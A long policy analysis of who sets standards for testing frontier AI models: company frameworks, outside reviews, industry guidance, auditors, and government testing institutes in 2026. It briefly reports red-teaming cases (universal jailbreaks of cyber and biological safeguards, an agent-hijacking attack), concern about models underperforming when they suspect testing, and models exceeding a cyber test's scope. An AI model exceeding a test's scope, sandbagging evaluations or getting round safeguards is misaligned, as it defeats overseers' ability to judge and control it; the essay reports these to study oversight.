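The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything, but it lists plans for a company past this threshold, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and systematically checking how its models behave. Another plan is for internal red-teaming to find more ways around the safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounties do. Anthropic had already set itself a version of this goal limited to chemical and biological weapons, and marked it as completed in October. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how Anthropic itself compared an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

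The determination could also make outside review compulsory. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold, and said that this conclusion did not rest on current models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy assigns to settle questions of interpretation, would decide whether the duty now applies.

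### What outside review added

METR's reviews have given the public information it would not otherwise have had. Readers of the August report learned from the November review how close the private figures were to two. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly.

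It is harder to show that METR caused Anthropic's change of position in November. On 2 November, three days before METR published, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's staff had already been working with the company's data for some time, so their questions may have influenced the change, but the dates don't show whether they did.

The terms of a review limit what the public learns from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The November terms were better in one respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's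 findings depended on them. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Readers therefore still can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement. This is better than having to trust Anthropic's, as they did before, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

### How well companies keep to their frameworks

Much of the evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's review of its first year found four kinds of lapse, including the gaps in elicitation. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending it. The company judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, on the grounds that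 rushing makes testing worse. That may well be true, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can extend it after missing it.

A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It also revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Anthropic had promised in its policy to maintain these filters, so it was departing from its own framework for most of a year without intending to or knowing it. The company now plans to commission an outside check on adherence about once a year, but the check will cover procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

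### How binding the frameworks are

State laws now require some developers to follow their own frameworks. Without those laws, the frameworks score low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' dimensions. They create no legal obligation, and Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". They specify procedure, such as when a report is due and who approves it, much more precisely than which test results are acceptable. They also delegate very little authority. The Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's reports, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August one, and an outside reviewer can criticise a release but cannot stop it.

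A developer that departs from its framework therefore mainly risks embarrassment, which is more likely if someone can notice the departure. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it harder for the company to break its policy quietly, but they do much less to prevent it from weakening the policy openly, as it did in February.

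Anthropic concedes in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Until governments set that up, it proposes that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work through voluntary schemes.

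## What authority do the Frontier Model Forum, standards bodies and auditors have?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, publishes guidance on testing frontier models, standards bodies have begun work on it, and auditors sell assessments. None of them can order a developer to do anything. Their authority depends on whether developers, governments and other testers adopt what they write. So far they have written much more about how to test than about how much testing is enough.

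### The developers' own association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support.

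The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a six-person board with one employee from each member firm, most of them in policy roles. Member firms also supply much of the content of the Forum's documents. The group behind its testing guidance "draws heavily on" the expertise of member firms and external experts, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page.

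The Forum also influences testing by funding tests. It runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and several philanthropists set up in 2023. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the test, and any who do are relying on its makers' view of which virology skills matter.

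### The April 2025 report on testing

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report, is the Frontier Model Forum's fullest account of how to test for dangerous capabilities. A company with a new model that is good at biology might begin with a relative capability assessment, which compares the model with one the company has already evaluated. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model that someone judged safe without safeguards, the company can stop there. The comparison takes days, because most of the tests are automated, but its result depends on the earlier judgement. The Forum accepts modest gains over the older model when both seem far from a dangerous level, but a long series of modest gains could add up to a large one. Some developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or how much time, should trigger deeper tests.

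If the comparison is inconclusive, staff can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as hands-on laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can make up for it. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level, the company can take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The method depends on choosing the right bottleneck, because a model that fails at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

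A threat simulation is a more direct test, in which novices work through a safe version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. Because these studies are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for every release. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed way to estimate real-world risk from the results.

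When to test depends on the threat. People with few resources can do serious damage only once a model is widely available, so the Forum thinks tests for that kind of misuse can wait until close to release. A model that might act on its own, deceive its testers or attract sophisticated thieves could be dangerous during training, so those tests may need to come earlier. The Forum also describes companies giving a model to trusted partners, or releasing it with tight usage limits, while testing continues, which suggests that "before release" means before general release.

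The Forum reports that most developers keep the staff who assess models separate from the staff who build them. It says developers "may choose" to separate the assessors from the final decision-makers too, which would shield the assessors from pressure to finish the project. The Forum is just as tentative about preregistration, which means writing down the method and scoring criteria before a test begins. It says this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover design flaws only once they start testing.

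The Forum's firmest advice is about testing methods. It lists several good practices, such as testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the same prompting techniques on every model in a comparison, and checking that the test questions were not in the training data. A developer that ignored these would be expected to explain why. Most of the rest describes what developers "may" do, so it is hard for a developer to violate. The Forum also acknowledges that the report gives no detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to need more safeguards. It leaves that question to future work, which would have to weigh "normative considerations about acceptable risk levels" as well as evidence.

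### The Forum's newer reports

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum addressed the use of outside assessors. They can check a developer's work, for instance by rerunning its tests, examine the model with their own methods, or provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A company that had only hired extra staff could therefore truthfully say that outsiders had taken part in its testing. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal ones but do not replace them.

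A February 2026 report from the Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The members have not agreed on how much help is too much. Their policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum concedes that each developer still has to judge what that means, which makes the companies' standards hard to compare. The broad consensus was also fragile. The report lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days later, and the current version has none.

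The Frontier Model Forum has since moved into more specialised areas. Its *Publications* list includes 2026 briefs on incident reporting (May), security for AI agents (June), and multilingual testing for weapons and cyber risks (July).

### Why formal standards lag behind

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers how a company should assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems in its AI work. It sets no tests for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could meet the standard while doing very little testing for them.

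Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the misuse of powerful models covers measuring dangerous capabilities, but it is voluntary. The Forum drew on it for its April 2025 report. In 2025 NIST also published an outline of a future standard on testing and evaluating AI, and the Forum sent comments that September.

None of these documents specifies how much elicitation is enough or which result should stop a release. The Forum noted in its August 2025 report that prescribed standards for outside assessments "do not exist at this time". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that auditors still had no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use.

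The delay is partly due to how standards bodies work. For an ISO standard, national standards bodies nominate experts, who write a draft in committee. Members comment on it, the experts revise it, and the members vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. This doesn't require unanimity, but it can still take a lot of negotiation. The process usually takes about three years.

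The resulting standard has a legitimacy that a company's policy lacks, because people from many countries and industries had the chance to object. But models can change a lot in the three years it takes to produce. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in that period, and models would be completing tasks about a thousand times as long as at the start. Even at a third of that pace, the tasks would be about ten times as long.

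Industry guidance is quicker to write, but it also goes out of date. In April 2025, the Forum did not yet see a significant risk from models deliberately underperforming on tests without being told to. Testers now need to recheck that assessment before relying on it because of how often Mythos 5.2 suspects it is being tested, although this does not show that the model underperforms.

NIST has tried to speed up standard-setting by writing early drafts itself and passing them to standards bodies. Another solution is to put only slow-changing matters in the formal standard, such as record-keeping and who reports to whom, and to leave the tests to documents that experts can update within weeks. Whoever wrote those documents would then have much of the authority over what counts as adequate testing. A formal standard is voluntary unless a contract or law gives it force, as EU law can for harmonised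 standards.

### Rules for developers and rules for auditors

Financial audits rely on two sets of standards. Accounting standards govern how a company reports its finances, for example when it may count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the report, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, sets the auditing standards for listed companies and inspects their auditors.

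For frontier AI, the equivalent of an accounting standard might specify how much effort a developer must put into elicitation, and the equivalent of an auditing standard might require the auditor to rerun a sample of the developer's tests. Work on auditing standards is further along. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, which mostly covers the relationship between evaluator and developer. For example, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay must not depend on the results. They also call for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

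Better auditors would not make up for a lack of rules for developers. An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework can confirm little more than that the developer followed it, and the developer can rewrite the framework. Even an excellent financial auditor would be in much the same position if a company could write its own definition of revenue.

### Four levels of assurance

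Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to have deep access to information that companies don't publish. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests of one system revealed no glaring problem | Better elicitation might reveal more; practice may differ from the documents |
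| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's tests held up when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Auditors can see all major training and deployment, and there are no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
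| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to its obligations even if it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, which it defines to include systems up to a year behind the best. It recommends that the most advanced companies aim for AAL-2 in the near term. These might include, for example, any company that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. The paper treats AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

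The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is large. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and look at a single system. Even if they assess that system correctly, they can be wrong about the company, for example because it uses another model internally with far wider permissions or loosens a filter a week after the audit. At AAL-2, auditors interview staff in several departments and verify that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

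The levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how demanding the standard is. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had met a very weak standard. A customer who saw only the words "very high assurance" could easily conclude that the model was very safe.

### Do auditors only apply the norm?

When a rule is precise, an auditor only has to check whether the company followed it. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy, and any auditor with access to the records could have confirmed that. But the policy now also calls for "significant effort" on elicitation. Neither the policy nor any accepted standard defines "significant", so an auditor would have to decide whether, say, two people working for two weeks was enough.

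Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work from predefined criteria, but acknowledge that nobody has yet developed adequate ones. They also want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria for success or failure, so that they don't merely validate the company's approach. An auditor who sets these criteria is deciding what the testing norm requires. That decision can become part of the norm in practice, without a formal vote, if other auditors copy it or developers plan their next tests around it.

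The Forum's documents could gain force in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw their criteria partly from industry best practice, and they cite the Forum as a source of emerging industry standards. Auditors could then come to expect practices that the Forum says developers "may" adopt.

Different auditors may reach very different answers. The White House accord of September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance, and stricter rules on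 who qualifies could bring it business. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* have a similar interest, since they work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions. These interests are a reason to be wary of the remedies they propose, but not to doubt that the criteria are missing.

An auditor with this much discretion needs to be independent, but developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor may hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also don't want auditors to depend on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but that is hard to meet in an industry with so few companies. If an auditor worked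 only for the Forum's six members and each paid the same, every client would provide about 17% of its income. A large general firm could easily stay under the limit, but it might have to hire technical specialists. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

Auditors influence companies mainly by publishing reports. If a company withholds information without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The company could still release its model, and a bad report would hurt the company only if customers, insurers, investors or regulators acted on it.

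### A standards authority run by developers

Three of the Forum's members now want a stronger body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), so it would help decide both the rules for developers and who checks them.

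The companies modeled their body on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The AI companies wanted federal oversight for their body too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. Without such powers or a government supervisor, it would resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than FINRA.

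There are good reasons to involve developers in writing the standards. They see new models first, know how far extra training can raise a score, and often find out first that a test no longer works. Outsiders working alone might require tests that every new model already passes. Public testers may also lack capacity. In the Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that some members of the working group doubt that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the resources to keep up. They had not settled whether the new authority should test models itself.

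Stricter tests would cost the same companies money and delay their releases. Out of self-interest, they could write lenient rules for themselves, or rules that they can afford to follow but their rivals can't. A million-dollar audit, for example, would be a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a small laboratory. 李 reports fears that the authority would shut out some competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

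The Forum's reports are most specific about testing methods, where its members' experience is valuable, and least specific about when a result should stop a release. Self-interest could explain this, since members have little to lose by agreeing on methods, but agreeing on when to stop a release could block their own next launch. A more charitable explanation is that acceptable risk is a public question that a trade association is right to leave alone. On either explanation, the developers' expertise gives them a strong claim to say how testers should examine a model, but a much weaker one to say how much risk everyone else should accept.

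## What can government testing institutes decide?

Government testing institutes employ technical experts and do not sell models, so they avoid the conflict of interest that weakens the developers' claim to set the standard. The best known are UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They could tell a developer that its testing was insufficient, but they cannot block a release, and their opinion would have no legal force of its own.

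### Mandates without powers

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 inside its science and technology ministry, without an Act of Parliament. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Its early account listed tests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, harmful effects on users and society, the ability to act in ways that limit human oversight, and weak safeguards. Its staff thought outside evaluations were useful for checking companies' claims and finding weaknesses, but could not certify a system as safe because the science was too young. A company that presented a good result as a safety certificate would be overstating the institute's findings.

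CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department. Its NIST page now uses a newer name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page lists no power to demand access to a model, delay a launch or order more tests.

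CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The second duty makes it harder for other countries to treat CAISI as a neutral judge of how strict testing rules should be, however good its measurements are.

### One round of testing, from access to publication

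OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a round of testing in detail. In May 2025, under a voluntary agreement, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These included the safeguards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had not yet released either product.

OpenAI gave the testers much more access than an attacker would have. They received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and disabled some safeguards so that the testers could probe others separately.

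The testers then looked, both by hand and with automated attacks, for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Several of these reports led to changes in the products. For example, after UK AISI found that harmful inputs or outputs could sometimes pass without triggering moderation, OpenAI corrected the configurations responsible. OpenAI also trained some of its classifiers further and used the institute's jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

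The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI published its account on 12 September. According to the company, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks near the end, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned first. UK AISI helped make the products safer, but OpenAI decided when they were safe enough, and its account mentions no level of resistance that the safeguards had to reach before launch.

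In the same account, CAISI did most of its work after a launch. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released version. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

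### Findings that did not stop a launch

Later tests show more clearly how little an institute's findings oblige a developer to do. In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the cycle of fixing and retesting that had worked well in 2025 was incomplete.

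UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks, and it launched the model even though UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

That decision may have been reasonable. OpenAI argues that causing severe harm takes a chain of steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so one jailbreak need not be enough. It also spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks and planned to keep testing after launch. But UK AISI had no authority to decide whether the remaining barriers were strong enough.

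An institute's findings can carry more weight when another part of government can act on them. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon researchers, rather than CAISI, had found the problem, which was a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and CAISI tested the new safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

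Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post quoted by GovConWire that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CAISI did part of the analysis, but the approval mattered because Lutnick's department could require an export licence. In exchange, Anthropic made promises that included reporting malicious activity to the government and helping develop standards for future models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

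### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research with the companies. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when the agreements were announced, some on unreleased models.

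The announcement specifies no minimum testing period before a launch and no amount of elicitation. It also has no procedure for when CAISI finds a serious problem and the developer disagrees. The agreements are supposed to drive "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer can decline to make them. Five leading developers now have a formal channel for government testing, but the announcement omits most of what a developer would need to judge whether it had tested enough.

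### When institutes test the same model

Governments can rely on one another's tests only if their institutes get similar results from the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has worked on this since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego. UK AISI (2026) reported that the members met again in Seoul that year.

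The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a source text. They found that small differences in method and in how engineers had optimised the model to run could affect the results.

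Competent teams can get different scores because they put different amounts of effort into elicitation or grade open-ended answers differently. A team that uses the same tasks to refine its prompts and to measure performance also tends to overestimate what the model can do, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for each.

These differences matter if a law or company policy uses a score as a threshold. Two institutes could both test a model competently and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, unless the rule also specified the method. The network has taken a step towards common methods by agreeing on some practices for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists them, along with questions the members had not settled.

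### Influence and its limits

Institutes can also spread their methods through software. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, an evaluation framework that it built and released as open source. Inspect includes tools for running a model as an agent and for having one model grade another's answers. A university or company that adopts Inspect doesn't have to build these tools itself, and may well keep some of the institute's choices about how to run a test.

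The institutes' reputation gives developers a reason to invite them to test models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on CAISI's and UK AISI's evaluations. Such a section helps the developer only if readers trust the institute more than they trust the company, so developers have some reason to accept criticism in exchange for credibility.

Developers can still withdraw their cooperation, and an institute that depends on it may be tempted to soften its findings. OpenAI's record is fairly encouraging. It let UK AISI test GPT-5.6 before launch even after the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 became public. But the institute's findings did not prevent either launch. It is harder to know how a developer would respond if an institute publicly advised it not to release a model that was ready for sale.

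Institutes can damage their own credibility too. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told the company in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of one of the institute's cyber tests.

CAISI is particularly exposed to political change. President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required developers to share safety test results with the government, and his administration at first took a hands-off approach. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*, an AFP story, described the May agreements as a policy shift and named Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, as the immediate cause. The story also cited reports that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos. An administration that revived government testing because of one model could also lose interest in it or give the work to another agency.

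Money is another constraint. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire budget would cover ten at most. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government currently lacks the capacity to handle extreme threats from frontier AI, and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities.

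### What laboratory tests miss

More money for pre-release testing would not satisfy Data & Society, a research institute. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, it objects to relying on "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment" for a few models labelled "frontier". It wants oversight throughout AI development and use, including audits, assessments of AI's wider effects, and privacy protections. It also criticises a proposed oversight working group that would reportedly include only government and industry, leaving out independent researchers, workers' organisations and the communities that AI affects.

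The ChatGPT Agent case supports part of this objection, since CAISI found the two flaws in the version people were already using. Data & Society points out that CAISI has called post-deployment monitoring "a crucial practice". The institutes have partly accepted the argument. The May agreements cover assessment after release, and UK AISI has proposed retesting a model when its developer adds a major feature or outsiders discover a new way to draw out its capabilities.

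Even so, retesting a model for cyber and weapons risks would reveal little about whether an employer was using it to reject job applicants unfairly, because that also depends on the employer's data and decisions. Laboratory tests remain necessary for dangers that would be hard to reverse after release. For example, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Data & Society's objection is therefore much stronger as an argument against treating a passed laboratory test as proof that a model is safe in use than as a reason to test less before release.

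### Bills to put CAISI in statute

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI by law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

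Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would have the centre develop voluntary testing standards and assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies choose to provide. The bill explicitly gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

The Senate bill could limit what the centre does with its findings. A company could label the material it supplies confidential, and then only that company and the centre could see it. Read literally, this would make it harder for the centre to involve experts from other agencies, as CAISI does now. The centre could still publish information that didn't identify the company, but this would tell customers little about any particular model. Developers might share more under these terms, but the centre's work would be less useful to the public.

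*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a broader House draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would write CAISI into statute and override many state AI laws, so support for the centre could become tied to a much more divisive question. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under a new Democratic majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, is already calling on the new Congress to set those standards.

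## Who decides under the US federal arrangements of 2026?

While Congress debates CAISI's future, the executive branch has made two arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decide which models the government should examine before release. The threshold is classified. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to put controls on their models and have outsiders check them. The companies write the standards themselves.

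### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes "such a determination", which seems to mean both where the threshold lies and which models cross it, in consultation with officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in designing the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision.

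The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help select "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to partners, so a three-day review would also fit the wording. The order doesn't specify how long before general release any of this should happen.

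Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and formal powers to evaluate frontier models, The Next Web reported, but Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI.

The threshold determines which models the government reviews but sets no standard for passing the review. The order does not specify how hard the agencies should try to draw out dangerous capabilities or what should happen if they find something alarming. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

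Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, another law firm's commentary, suggests that the benchmark could be a move away from defining powerful models by the computing power used to train them. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but a developer can't run a classified benchmark itself the way it can calculate the computing power it used.

### A framework that stayed private

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

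The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies, and some of its contents later leaked. According to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the document defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used it.

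Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but a company that already has a launch date and a marketing campaign will find it much harder to act on a bad result. Late testing would also miss any danger from a model that a company had been using internally for months.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that nearly everything of interest was redacted. He learned little except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

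The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to supply. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28, mostly emails, were sent to tell AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the scheme.

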